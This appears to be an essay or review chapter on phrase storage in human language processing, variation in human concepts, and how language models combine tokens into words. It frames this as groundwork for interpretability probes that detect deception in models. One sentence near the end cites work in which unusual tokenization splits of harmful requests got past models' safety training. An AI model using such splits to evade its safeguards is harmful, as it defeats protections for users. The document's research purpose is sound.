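All of these results might have a simpler explanation. A listener who hears "a drink of" can expect "milk", and an expected word is easy to process. Onnis and Huettig (2021) suggest that "a drink of" activates "milk" more strongly than "tea" before either word arrives (*Can prediction and retrodiction explain whether frequent multi-word phrases are accessed 'precompiled'*). When "milk" arrives, it sends activation back to "a drink of", which often precedes it. The two reinforce each other, so people respond faster even though memory contains no entry for the phrase.

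Onnis and Huettig also doubt that memory could hold so many phrases. The speech to children they counted contains about 40,500 different words but nearly 2.5 million different four-word sequences. These sequences also overlap, so if "you know" is a stored unit, people must either build "you know what?" from it or store the longer phrase separately. Phrase frequency has an effect across its whole range, with no threshold above which phrases begin to behave like stored units.

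To test their explanation, they reanalysed the phrases from the two studies of four-word sequences. They measured how unexpected each last word was by its surprisal:

surprisal = −log P(last word | preceding words)

They also computed a backward version, the surprisal of the first three words given the last. They then tested which measures best predicted whether the original researchers had labelled a phrase "frequent" or "infrequent". Phrase frequency predicted the label when it was the only measure of the phrase. When they added both kinds of surprisal, each predicted the label, with coefficients of −0.52 (forward) and −0.40 (backward), and the coefficient for frequency fell to −0.02, indistinguishable from zero.

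This result is weaker than it looks because the design of the original studies ties frequency to predictability. Suppose a corpus contains "when we go" 1,000 times, "when we go out" 200 times and "when we go in" 20 times. "When we go out" is ten times as frequent as "when we go in". Its last word is also ten times as predictable, because the probability of "out" after "when we go" is 200/1,000, or 0.2, and that of "in" is 20/1,000, or 0.02. The two ratios must match for any pair of phrases with the same first three words. Surprisal may have predicted the labels better than raw frequency because the original researchers labelled each phrase relative to its partner, and dividing by the count of the shared words puts all the pairs on a similar scale. Onnis and Huettig also predicted labels, not response times, so their analysis doesn't show which quantity made participants faster. It does show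 that the original experiments aren't evidence for storage over prediction.

Predictability could also explain the other evidence. "Groom" is likely after "bride and", more so than "bride" is after "groom and", and "party" is likely after "third". Speakers also shorten words such as "the" and "of" when the context makes them predictable, which might explain the short "don't" in "I don't know".

Prediction also has an advantage in explaining how people read phrases whose words can move. Sui and colleagues review studies in which people read both "provide some of the information" and "information was provided" faster than comparable new combinations. A stored string "provide information" would match neither phrase. Links between the words "provide" and "information" would explain both results, but so would a stored entry that specifies a phrase's grammar rather than its exact string, such as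 a superlemma.

A network with no units for phrases can still reproduce the effects of phrase frequency, much as the Discriminative Lexicon Model reproduces the effects of word frequency. *Multi-word units in a discriminative framework* (Lensink and Baayen, 2017) describes one such network, which Harald Baayen and colleagues built in 2013. It connects pairs of letters directly to individual words.

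### Replies from speech

Defenders of storage can point to speakers, who already know what they are about to say. In picture-naming experiments, participants describing coloured drawings with short phrases began sooner when the whole phrase was more frequent, but the noun's frequency made no difference. If they had retrieved the noun separately, they should have started sooner when it was common. Links between the adjective and the noun might still speed up retrieval, but they don't explain why the noun's frequency had no effect.

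Slips of the tongue also suggest that people store some phrases as wholes. Speakers sometimes say "add ups" for "adds up", putting the verb's ending after the whole phrase as if "add up" were a single verb. In an experiment designed to provoke such slips, speakers were most likely to make them when the phrase was frequent but its individual words were not, as in "settle down". A strong expectation that "up" will follow "add" would not easily explain why the "-s" moves.

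Brain recordings are less decisive. In 2017, Siyanova-Chanturia and colleagues compared responses to "fork" in the familiar phrase "knife and fork" and the rare phrase "spoon and fork". The N400, a brain response about 400 milliseconds after a word, is larger when the word is unexpected. It was smaller for "fork" in the familiar phrase. "Spoon" and "fork" are closely related in meaning, so association between the nouns is not enough to explain the difference. But "knife and" also predicts "fork" better than "spoon and" does, so the result could reflect either a phrase stored as a whole or prediction from the preceding words.

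Prediction explains the advantage for idioms less well, because Swinney and Cutler found that advantage at different levels of predictability between words. In *Is all formulaic language created equal?*, Carrol and Conklin (2020) recorded eye movements and found that people read idioms, binomials and other common word pairs faster than control phrases. Phrase frequency accounted for much of the advantage in each case. Predictability also contributed for binomials, while for idioms the other factors were how familiar the phrase was and how far its meaning could be divided among its words. Prediction may therefore explain more of the advantage for some kinds of phrase than for others.

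### Listening for "up"

Whether people store a phrase whole or only predict its next word should affect how easily they find a word inside it. If they only predict, "up" should be easier to hear the more often it follows a given verb. If they retrieve the phrase whole, they may recognize "pick up" first and have to take it apart to find "up", which should slow them down.

Anna Sosa and James MacFarlane found in 2002 that listeners were slow to detect "of" in very frequent sequences such as "sort of". But people often say "sorta", so there may have been little "of" to hear. Vsevolod Kapatsinski and Joshua Radicke then used "up" in a study in *Formulaic Language* (Corrigan, Moravcsik and colleagues, 2009). Participants responded as soon as they heard "up" in speech, either inside a longer word or after a verb, as in "sign up" and "run up". The researchers compared response times across verb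 phrases of different frequencies.

Listeners detected "up" faster in phrases of medium frequency than in rare ones, but they slowed down again in the most frequent phrases. Kapatsinski and Radicke attributed the speedup to prediction, because listeners expect "up" more as a phrase becomes more frequent. Prediction alone does not explain the slowdown, which they attributed to listeners storing the most frequent phrases as wholes and retrieving them so readily that this delays access to "up".

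Zachary Houghton extended the experiment in a 2025 dissertation. Houghton and colleagues report that the pattern also holds for highly predictable phrases, in which "up" is likely given the verb. This is hard to explain by prediction alone, because listeners can have trouble detecting a word where they have most reason to expect it.

The slowdown might still come from sound rather than memory, since speakers pronounce words less clearly in frequent phrases. A later experiment tested this by having 38 Americans listen for "to" after verbs such as "have", "need" and "pretend". The researchers recorded each sentence twice, once with a clear "to" and once with a shortened one, as in "pretenda". When "to" was clear, listeners got faster as the combination became more frequent, from about 600–750 milliseconds for the rarest combinations to 400–500 for the most frequent. When "to" was shortened,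 response times followed a shallow U-shaped curve, but the pattern narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

These results weaken the case that frequency alone makes a word harder to notice in a phrase, at least for "to". The researchers proposed that listeners retrieve a phrase as a unit when its pronunciation suggests one, so "needa" activates a unit that a careful "need to" does not. Phrases would then still be stored whole, but whether listeners retrieved one that way would depend on its pronunciation as well as on the phrase itself. "Up" and "to" may also differ. "Pick up" has a meaning of its own, whereas "to" in "need to" is mostly grammatical, so listeners may have more reason to store "pick up" as a unit.

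### Frequent is not the same as predictable

"Have to" is very frequent, but "have" usually precedes something else, so it is a poor cue for "to". "Deign to" is rare, but anyone who hears "deign" can expect "to" next. Houghton and colleagues measure the frequency of a verb phrase with "up" by the logarithm of its count, and its predictability by

log-predictability = log( count(verb + up) / (count(verb) − count(verb + up)) )

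The fraction gives the odds that "up" follows the verb. Suppose a corpus contains "go" 100,000 times, 2,000 of them followed by "up", and "conjure" 100 times, 80 of them followed by "up". "Go up" is 25 times as frequent as "conjure up", but the odds of "up" are 2,000/98,000, or about 0.02, after "go" and 80/20, or 4, after "conjure". The natural logarithms of these odds are about −3.9 and 1.4. Since a phrase can be frequent even when the odds of "up" are low, and rare even when they are high, researchers can use phrases like these to estimate the effect of each quantity while holding the other constant. They can't do this with pairs that share their first three words.

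Frequency and predictability could both lead people to store a phrase. Frequency gives them more occasions to memorize it. Predictability makes the parts less useful on their own, because someone who hardly ever meets "conjure" without "up" has little need for a separate entry for "conjure". Experiments that separate the two have produced conflicting results about what predictability does. In Houghton's work, "up" in highly predictable phrases behaved like part of a stored whole. In the experiment with "to", listeners detected a shortened "to" steadily faster as predictability rose, but predictability had no reliable effect on how fast they detected a clear one, as we would expect if they used the verb to fill in a sound they had barely heard.

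The evidence that people store idioms whole is strong, and slips such as "add ups" suggest that some frequent phrases also act as units. Even Onnis and Huettig, who propose that people build phrases by default, allow that people can store and retrieve some of them whole. The evidence that a stored whole hides its parts is weaker, since it rests mainly on detection times for a few short words. Listeners in the "to" experiment still detected "to" in 92% of the clear cases and 79% of the shortened ones. These results suggest that a detector of "up" would respond more weakly or later in "pick up" than in "up the hill", but would rarely fail to respond.

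## Do people's concepts match their words?

A detector for the spoken word "up" has a definite target because anyone can check whether a speaker said it, but nobody can check for deception in that way. If the people who label a probe's training examples attach different concepts to the word "deception", the probe has no single target, regardless of what the model represents.

### Sorting alike, naming differently

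In 1999, Barbara Malt and colleagues asked speakers of English, Spanish and Chinese to name household containers and to sort them by similarity. The three groups sorted the containers in much the same way but named them differently, so perceived similarity alone did not determine the names. A probe named "bottle" would therefore depend on English naming habits as well as on what bottles have in common.

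The differences go well beyond containers. *Centroid analysis* describes a comparison of 1,010 concepts in 41 languages, which found that meanings vary between languages with little geographical, historical or cultural proximity. It also describes an analysis of 500 Reddit users, whose word meanings differed between users and, for the same user, between topics.

### How many concepts of a finch?

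Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, estimated how many variants of a common noun's meaning exist among speakers of one language. They gave each of 1,799 Americans one word, the name of an animal or a politician. A participant given "finch" answered 36 questions such as whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. Participants saw each question twice and gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases.

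The researchers then sorted the participants into groups with a statistical model that prefers few groups but also wants the members of a group to answer alike. Before it sees any answers, the model gives each possible grouping the probability

P(grouping) = Γ(θ) θ^k / Γ(n + θ) × Γ(x₁) × … × Γ(x_k)

where n is the number of people, k the number of groups, x₁ to x_k the sizes of the groups, and Γ(m) = (m − 1)! for whole numbers. The researchers set θ to 1. For three people, a single group then has probability 1/3, while three separate groups have probability 1/6.

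The answers can override this preference. The model assumes that two people in the same group agree on a question 88% of the time, as often as participants agreed with themselves. With only two participants, each agreement would multiply the odds that they belong in the same group by about 1.76, and each disagreement by about 0.24. The model would therefore put them in one group if they disagreed on up to 10 of the 36 questions and in separate groups if they disagreed on more.

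With up to 100 participants per word, the model found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. A larger sample would probably contain further groups, so the researchers borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed. In its basic form,

estimated total = S + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁²/(2f₂)

where S is the number of groups found, f₁ the number with one member and f₂ the number with two. Many single-member groups suggest that more remain to be found. Suppose 100 people fall into ten groups, four with one member and two with two. The formula adds about 4, for a total of 14. With a refined version, Marti and colleagues estimated 5 to 50 variants per word, and they conclude that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty. In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions such as "Is a finch smart?", and the estimates ranged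 from 6 to 66.

These numbers depend on how different people's answers must be for the model to put them in separate groups. Participants answered each question twice in one session and may have remembered their first answer. If they did, the 88% figure overstates how stable their concepts are, and the model puts people in separate groups too readily. Marti and colleagues think their counts are more likely to be too low, because they asked about only a few animals and politicians.

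Whether the groups differ in what the word means to them is also debatable. Two people can disagree about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale and still call the same birds penguins. The estimates therefore concern what people associate with a word more than what they apply it to, but a probe's labels depend on how people apply the word. A 1973 study by the linguist William Labov, which Marti and colleagues cite, is more relevant here. It found that people draw the line between cups and bowls at different heights and widths, and that they disagree more about unusual vessels than about typical ones.

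People also fail to notice such differences. Marti and colleagues asked participants how many people out of 100 would give the same answer they did. Participants typically guessed about two-thirds, even for answers that almost nobody else gave. *Avoiding Conflict* argues that speakers can coordinate without sharing the same concepts, so the mistake may do little damage in everyday talk.

### One word, several senses

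Even a single person uses many words in more than one way. Linguists call this homonymy when the meanings are unrelated, as with the "bank" of a river and a "bank" that lends money, and polysemy when they are related. In "The book weighed five pounds," "book" means the physical object, while in "The book was refuted" it means the contents.

*Representation of Different Types of Adjectival Polysemy in the Mental Lexicon* describes three accounts of how people store a word's related senses. On the first, people store one core entry for the word and work out the sense from context. On the second, they store a separate entry for each sense. On the third, a hybrid, they store senses close to the literal one together with it and more distant senses separately.

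Jennifer Rodd and colleagues found in 2002 that people are slower to recognize words with several unrelated meanings and faster to recognize words with many related senses. *What is semantic diversity and why does it facilitate visual word recognition?* reports the same pattern in two larger sets of response times. The usual explanation is that unrelated meanings have separate mental entries that compete, while related senses share an entry. But Rodd's participants only had to decide whether each item was a real word, which doesn't require choosing a sense.

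Results differ when a task requires a particular sense of a word. In 2001, Devorah Klein and Gregory Murphy asked people whether short phrases made sense. People responded faster to "daily paper" after another phrase about newspapers than after one like "wrapping paper", as we would expect if they stored the two senses separately.

The hybrid account is consistent with both results because it lets storage depend on how the senses are related. People describing pictures in one experiment avoided the word "chicken" when both the bird and the meat were present, so they seem to have noticed that one word covered both. They often still used "glass" when a drinking glass and a sheet of glass were present. Many animals share their names with their meat, whereas the link between the two kinds of glass is specific to that word. *Metaphor Is Between Metonymy and Homonymy*, a study of brain responses,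 makes a similar distinction. Literal senses may share one representation with metonymic senses, in which a word stands for something closely connected with what it usually refers to. Metaphorical senses behave partly like the unrelated meanings of homonyms.

Programmers say they "kill" a process when they stop a program from running. If metaphorical senses are partly separate from literal ones, a programmer who says this may hardly use the concept that applies to killing a person. Annotators who labeled text by the word alone would give both uses the same label.

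### Concepts without a word

People also form concepts that have no word. In *Ad hoc categories* (1983), Barsalou gives the example of things to take from one's home during a fire, which include children, a dog, a stereo and a blanket. These things have little in common except that somebody wants to save them, whereas birds resemble one another in many ways, since animals with feathers also tend to fly and build nests.

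Barsalou tested whether people see such categories without being told the goal. Twenty-four students read sets of four items and tried to name a category for each set. Half first read a short story about a character whose goal made the category useful. With the story, the 12 labels for a set expressed slightly more than two different concepts on average. Without it, they expressed almost six. For sets of fruit, birds and sports, students agreed almost perfectly even without a story.

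An ad hoc category can have better and worse members. For "things not to eat on a diet", a food is more typical the more calories it has, whether or not it resembles the other members. Ad hoc categories can also become established through use. After people had used some of them repeatedly for a week, the items brought the category to mind as reliably as "apple" does "fruit".

A salesperson might similarly form a category of things this particular customer must not find out, such as a cracked hinge, next week's discount and a rival's lower price. English has no word for this category, but it could guide what the salesperson says. An observer who didn't know the salesperson's goal might not see what the items have in common.

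### Do words shape concepts?

Researchers disagree about how closely thought depends on words. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Human Reasoning* contrasts the view that people think partly in language with the view that they form thoughts without it and use words only to communicate them.

Gary Lupyan has argued that words help form concepts. In the experiments described in *Language is not Just for Talking*, participants learned which "aliens" to approach and which to avoid, with feedback after every response. Those who also saw a nonsense name for each kind learned faster, although the names gave no extra information. Learning a nonverbal association did not help.

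Names can also make different people's concepts more alike. Suffill, van Paridon and Lupyan (2024), in *Mind Melds*, showed participants unfamiliar shapes of two kinds. One group heard "talp" or "gek" with each shape, and another heard white noise. All participants then arranged 20 shapes on a screen by similarity, and the researchers correlated the distances in each person's arrangement with those in everyone else's. The average correlation was 0.20 with names, 0.12 with noise and 0.11 among people who had never seen the shapes before, so seeing the shapes without names made almost no difference. In a second experiment, with distorted circles and squares, the figures were 0.35 with names, 0.27 with noise and 0.21 without prior exposure.

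Even with names, people's arrangements were far from identical. The experiments also used shapes that participants had known for only a few minutes, while Malt's participants had handled containers all their lives. Names may matter most while a concept is new, and experience with the objects may matter more later.

The case for separating language from thought comes mainly from neuroscience. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) starts with the language network, a set of areas in the left half of the brain that respond when people listen, read, speak or write. These areas are largely inactive when people do arithmetic, reason logically, read computer code or think about what someone else believes. Some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language through brain damage, can still do mathematics, work out causes and understand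 other people's beliefs. Other people, whose language is intact, reason poorly.

Other studies of aphasia are less favourable to this view. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* describes patients who had to discover the rule for sorting a set of cards. Seventy percent completed at least two of the six categories, but none of those patients had severely impaired comprehension. Patients who had mainly lost grammar often did well, so understanding words may matter more to such tasks than grammar does. Fedorenko and colleagues point out that brain damage can impair both language and reasoning because the brain areas involved lie close together. If so, patients who lose both are weaker evidence about whether reasoning depends on language than a patient who loses language and still reasons well.

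Even a test without words may involve language. *Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought*, a brain-imaging study of native signers, gives the example of arranging pictures into a story, and calls the evidence on how language and thought relate inconclusive. In *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, Watumull replies to Fedorenko and colleagues that language creates thoughts as well as expressing them, but argues from linguistic theory and aesthetics.

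Lupyan's results are compatible with much of what Fedorenko and colleagues found, because a name could help someone learn a concept that they later use without the name. The evidence from aphasia matters more for probes, since it suggests that people can use a concept when they can't retrieve the word for it. Deceiving someone, for example, requires keeping track of what they believe, and some people with very little language can apparently do this.

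### What counts as deception?

Annotators will agree that a seller who calls a broken laptop new is deceptive. They may disagree about less typical cases, such as these:

- *A bluff*: a poker player with a weak hand raises the bet so that the others will think it is strong.
- *Role-play*: a user asks a chatbot to play a pirate, and it replies that it has buried gold in Jamaica.
- *A misleading truth*: a customer asks whether a laptop is reliable, and the seller answers that nobody has ever returned one. The laptop went on sale that morning.

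Suppose three annotators each have a reasonable definition of "deceptive". Ana counts a reply or action as deceptive if it states something false. Ben counts it if it is meant to create a false belief. Chloe uses Ben's definition but also requires that the other person be entitled to expect honesty, so she doesn't count bluffing in poker.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken laptop called new | yes | yes | yes |
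| Bluff | no | yes | no |
| Role-play | yes | no | no |
| Misleading truth | no | yes | yes |

Ana and Ben disagree on every borderline case, but the usual check on labels might not reveal it. If 30 of 1,000 examples are borderline and the rest are clear, Ana and Ben agree on 97% of the examples, which looks like a shared concept. If they resemble the participants in Marti's study, each will also expect the other to agree on the remaining 3%.

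A probe that learned Ana's concept perfectly would respond to the pirate but not to the seller's misleading answer. It would be wrong both times by Ben's definition. Measuring the model more precisely can't settle which of them is right, because they disagree about what the word means. Someone has to choose a definition before the labelling starts, and a probe that misses the bluff may be correctly applying the definition used for its labels.

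## How do language models turn tokens into words?

Even when everyone agrees on what "deceptive" means, a probe for it can fail because of how language models process text. A model receives text as tokens, and many words are split into several tokens that mean little by themselves. The model has to combine these tokens into a representation of the word, and a probe can read the word only at a position and layer where the model has already done so.

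### Why tokens cut across morphemes

*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a byte-pair tokenizer splits a new text by starting from single bytes and joining frequent pairs in the order it learned them. The tokenizer therefore always splits a given word after a space into the same tokens, whatever the sentence is about.

The resulting tokens are frequent strings, which need not be morphemes. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Llama 2, an openly available model from Meta, whose tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". The token "he" combines the "h" of "north" with the "e" of "east".

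Very frequent words can be single tokens even when they share a root with other words. "Government", "governance" and "governor" are one token each in GPT-4, so none of them contains a token for "govern".

The share of words that a tokenizer splits into several tokens depends on the language and on how rare the words are. In *How Much Semantic Information is Available in Large Language Model Tokens?*, Haslett and Cai ran three generations of GPT tokenizers on common words from 41 languages. Most words took several tokens in every language except English, where about a third did. In a larger English sample of 57,531 words from films and television, two-thirds took several tokens.

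Tokens that don't line up with a word's morphemes, its smallest meaningful parts, can still carry information about its meaning. GPT-4's tokenizer splits "encodings" into "enc" and "odings", but "enc" also begins the related words "encoders" and "encodified". Haslett and Cai found that two words sharing a token are closer in meaning, on average, than two words sharing a string of the same length. When a pair of words shared both a token and a morpheme, the token and morpheme had the same form in only 42% of cases for GPT-4o and 21% for GPT-2. These percentages are approximate because the program that identified the morphemes makes mistakes.

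### Assembling the word at its last token

Researchers call the process by which a model's early layers combine tokens into a representation of a whole word detokenization. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, gave the account that most later work starts from. For "unhappiness", which their example splits into "un", "h" and "appiness", it runs as follows:

1. In the first few layers, attention adds information from "un" and "h" to the vector at "appiness".
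2. Feed-forward layers then add a vector for the whole word at that same position, until it dominates the activation there.

These models have to form their representation of a whole word at its last token, because they process each token using only that token and the ones before it. After "un", for example, the text could continue as "unlikely" or as another word.

Kaplan and colleagues first tested whether activations differ between words and nonwords. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling tokens between the words, keeping endings such as "ing" at the end. A classifier labelled each activation as word or nonword based on its four nearest neighbours. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which has 32 layers, the classifier did little better than chance in the first layers and reached 89% accuracy at layer 13. At the second-to-last token of longer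 words, it reached only 61%.

The researchers then tested whether they could recover the word from the model's activation. They split single-token words, turning "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and checked whether the activation at "ts" was closer to the model's input vector for "cats" than to any other token's. They did the same with typos, which also break words into unusual tokens. Words outside the vocabulary have no input vector to compare with, so the researchers instead inserted the activation into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word.

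| Input | Best layers | Recovered at best layer | Recovered at any layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token words, artificially split | 15 | over 80% | 93.2% |
| Single-token words with a typo | about 15 | about 40% | 66% |
| Words outside the vocabulary | 5–7 | 64% | 77.4% |

The last row comes from a different test, so its layers and rates aren't directly comparable with the others. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the 22.6% of words they never recovered may be missing from the model's inner lexicon. But the model might represent some of these words in a form that the repetition prompt can't recover.

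The evidence for the attention step comes from 5,571 two-token words. In the first two or three layers, the last token attended strongly to the one before it. This attention then fell by up to 90%. Single-token words attended less to the preceding token at first and more in later layers.

To test the feed-forward step, the researchers split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and deleted the feed-forward updates that resembled the whole word. This affected about 5% of layers and cut recovery of the whole word from 85% to 18%, while deleting the same number of random updates had almost no effect. Some of that drop follows from the design, because the same measure selected the updates and scored the result. A second experiment avoided this problem by splitting country names in two and testing whether the model could name the capital. It did so correctly 88% of the time, compared with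 74% after random updates were deleted and 41% after the deletion of updates that resembled the country's name. The model therefore uses the assembled word when it answers.

### What token erasure showed

If the last position comes to represent the whole word, it may no longer represent the individual tokens. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues tested this in 2024 with linear probes trained on 428,000 tokens of varied text. Each probe used the activation at one position to predict the token at that position, one of the three before it, or the one after it. They trained a separate probe for each layer and target position.

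At the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", the probes quickly got worse in the early layers at identifying that token and the ones before it. The same happened at the last token of multi-token words in Wikipedia articles, but not at other positions. Feucht and colleagues called this erasure and took it as a sign that the model was combining the tokens into a single item.

They turned the effect into a score for any sequence of n tokens:

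score = (drop for the last token itself + drops inside the sequence − drops outside it) / (1 + 2n)

A drop is the decrease, between layers 1 and 9, in the probability that a probe gives to the correct token. For each token in the sequence, the score counts the drops for the two tokens before it. For example, "patrolling" in "officers were patrolling" might be split into "pat" and "rolling". At "rolling", suppose the drop is 0.7 for "rolling" itself, 0.8 for "pat" and 0.1 for "were". At "pat", suppose it is 0.1 each for "were" and "officers". The three drops for tokens outside "patrolling" are subtracted and the total is divided by the number of drops, which gives a score of (0.7 + 0.8 − 0.3)/5 = 0.24. Subtracting the outside drops lowers the score of sequences that start in the middle of a longer item, such as "gary" in "Calgary".

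An algorithm then cut documents into the highest-scoring pieces that did not overlap. From 500 Wikipedia articles, it recovered about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2, of which 44.9% were multi-token words or names, but it found less than 2% of the multi-token words in those articles. For Llama 3, whose vocabulary is four times as large, only 3 to 5% of the recovered sequences were words or names, depending on the text. Many of the others were code or longer expressions such as "gold medalists". Llama 3 may need to assemble fewer words, but nobody has a list of its true units to check the results against. The score is therefore too unreliable to list what a model treats as a word.

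Later work also suggests that erasure only makes a word's tokens hard to read at its last position, and that the model can still access them at their own positions. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) studied attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that each move information between positions separately. When a model copies text, some heads attend to the next token to be copied, while others attend to the end of the next word and copy the word as a whole.

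When researchers disabled the word-copying heads in Llama 2, the model got worse at translating and producing synonyms but could still copy nonsense. When they disabled the token-copying heads instead, the model failed to copy nonsense but could still do tasks that depend on meaning. It could copy ordinary English words in both cases, because either set of heads was enough to copy them. With 32 token-copying heads disabled, the model paraphrased a sentence that it would otherwise have repeated exactly.

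The heads that carry whole words show that later parts of the model also read a word at its last token, which is useful evidence for deciding where to place a probe.

### Which components do the work?

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, looked for detokenization in GPT-2 without running the model on any text. They expanded the formula for first-layer attention into six terms. One depends only on which two tokens are involved and is, apart from a scaling factor,

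affinity = e(current) · W · e(earlier)

where e is a token's input vector and W is a table of weights belonging to one attention head. For the current token "iens", the researchers computed the affinity with all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. In two heads "sap" came first, which gives "sapiens", and in one of them "Al" came second, which gives "Aliens". Two other terms depend only on position and favour nearby tokens. Together they lead a head to attend to a token that is close by and often precedes the current one.

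Kamoda and colleagues analysed only the first layer of one small model. They also note that their account doesn't explain how the model turns off this attention for words that don't need to be assembled from several tokens.

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) separated the two steps by experiment. They split single-token words in two and measured how closely the activation at the last piece, near the end of the model, matched the activation for the unsplit word. A close match counted as success. In Llama 2, "po" + "or" matched "poor" well, but "err" + "or" matched "error" badly. Both end in "or", so the difference has to come from the first piece. Busigin and Pinter then copied one component's output from a successful run into a failed one and measured how far the result moved towards the successful word.

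For pairs like these, copying the attention output of the model's second layer closed 53% of the gap. In pairs that shared their first piece, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od", copying the attention output closed only 1%, while copying the feed-forward output of the same layer closed 53%. So attention brings in information about the earlier piece, and the feed-forward network combines that information with the last piece. In ordinary two-word sequences such as "the cat", which need no assembly, copying the attention output had about an eighth of the effect.

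The same two steps appeared in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested, but at different depths. Models whose attention uses the distance between tokens mostly needed one to five layers. Models that learn a separate vector for each position, as GPT-2 does, needed five to ten. Kamoda's first-layer result therefore probably covers only the start of the process in GPT-2.

Busigin and Pinter dispute Kaplan and colleagues' claim that the feed-forward network retrieves a stored word. When they multiplied the network's output by factors from 0 to 4, the match with the whole word changed smoothly, so they conclude that the network does not look the word up as a discrete entry. But scaling a vector that the network had retrieved whole could also have a gradual effect. Kaplan and colleagues also describe a "soft" lexicon that combines several vectors and may store a word in more than one layer,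 so the two accounts are closer than the terms "retrieve" and "compose" suggest.

*Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2026) questions whether models combine a word's tokens in particular layers. The researchers gave models tasks such as naming the term for a definition, and partway through the computation they replaced the activations of each word's tokens with a single activation. If the last token already represented the whole word, keeping only its activation should have reduced accuracy very little. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, doing this a quarter of the way through the layers reduced accuracy by 95%, and doing it three-quarters of the way through still reduced it by 60%. In GPT-2 large and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, doing it a quarter of the way through reduced accuracy by less than 20%.

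Averaging the activations of a word's tokens reduced Llama 3's performance by only 6% at a quarter of the depth. Information the model needed was apparently still spread over the word's positions. Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that composition is distributed across the depth of the network. This contradicts the earlier results less directly than it seems to, because a model can identify the word at its last token and still use the earlier positions, as the token-copying heads do. The intervention also shortens the sequence in a way that never occurred in training. The experiment still shows that the activation at a word's last token cannot fully replace those of all its tokens.

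### The split leaves a trace

If detokenization worked perfectly, how a tokenizer split a word would not affect the model's answers. In English, the split often has little effect. Zheng and colleagues gave models text with randomly chosen splits, and across 20 benchmarks a Qwen model kept 93.4% of its usual performance, a Llama model 87.7% and an OLMo model 73.1%. These models had been trained to follow instructions. Models without that training seemed to treat the odd splits as misspellings and imitated them, producing words such as "haviin".

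This robustness is weaker outside English. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested three models in 27 languages. Random splits reduced performance by an average of 23.7% for Llama, 11.4% for Qwen and 9.9% for Gemma. The losses were larger in languages whose words already take more tokens. Ghosh and Jyothi also cite work in which deliberately chosen splits of harmful requests got past models' safety training without changing the text.

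Even a word's normal split into tokens can mislead a model. In *Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models*, Haslett asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 which of five words was unlike the others. In one English set, all five words ended in "-ing", but the last token was "ing" in "fermenting", "professing", "captioning" and "enveloping", and "pering" in "whimpering". Across 12 European languages, GPT-4 and GPT-4o picked the word with the different last token 34% of the time. When all five words had the same last token, they picked the corresponding word about 20% of the time, the rate expected by chance.

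The question left open what kind of difference to look for, so the models may have been responding to form rather than meaning. Haslett's experiments with Chinese characters are more direct. Many characters contain a radical, a component that hints at the meaning, such as the "grass" radical in the characters for "tea" and "stem". Because of how computers encode them, characters that share a radical often begin with the same token, but the match is imperfect. Haslett asked the models to rate the similarity in meaning of pairs of characters from 1 to 5. A shared first token raised the rating by about a quarter of a point for GPT-4o and three-quarters for Llama 3, after allowing for shared radicals and for how similarly people use the characters.

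Giving every character its own token would not solve the problem. When GPT-4 was asked whether two characters shared a radical, and they did, it gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.99 if each character was three tokens, but 0.22 if each was a single token. Characters with the same radical nearly always begin with the same byte, so GPT-4 probably relied on matching tokens. That clue is missing when each character is a single token, much as the single token for "governor" doesn't show that the word contains "govern".

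### How far the comparison with readers goes

Some of this resembles theories of how people read words. A model cannot work out the meaning of "patrolling" from "pat" and "rolling", just as a reader cannot work out "casualty" from "casual", so both must have learned something about the whole word. Frequent words also tend to stay whole. Byte-pair encoding tends to give them a single token, and in the race model of Baayen and colleagues, readers find a common word in memory before they finish parsing it.

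But the race model leaves both routes open for every word, whereas a language model's tokenizer fixes the route before the first layer runs. "Government" is always a single token, and "northeastern" is always split into several, however often it appeared in training. For words of several tokens, this is closer to the theory that readers take every word apart, except that the pieces don't have to look like morphemes. When readers briefly find "corn" in "corner", the remaining "er" at least looks like a suffix, but no theory of reading predicts that they would split off a piece like "pering".

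The difference matters most for rare words. A person who has never seen "misgovern" can understand it through "govern". GPT-4 receives "mis", "g" and "overn", which splits "govern" across two tokens and makes the connection harder to recover. It may still do so, since models can infer the letters inside their tokens far better than chance.

Feucht and colleagues compare language models to people whose reading is impaired by brain damage. Psychologists describe one route for reading that turns letters into sounds and another that goes directly to a word's meaning. One patient who had lost the first route read "canary" as "parrot". A model without its token-copying heads makes similar substitutions when it paraphrases. The comparison is about how the model copies words it has already assembled, so it doesn't show that models recognize words as people do.

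Whether a language model has entries for words is as hard to settle as whether people do. The Discriminative Lexicon Model computes meanings from overlapping strings of letters without storing any words, and Busigin and Pinter's account of the feed-forward network is broadly similar. Recovering "unhappiness" from an activation shows that the language model arrived at the word, but not whether it found an entry or computed the result from the pieces.

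### Where a probe has to look

A probe that reads the activation at "pat" cannot detect "patrolling", because the model has not yet processed "rolling". In Kaplan's word test, reading one token earlier reduced accuracy from 89% to 61%, not far above guessing. A probe trained on single-token words and applied at every position will therefore score low on the early pieces of longer words, regardless of what the model represents later.

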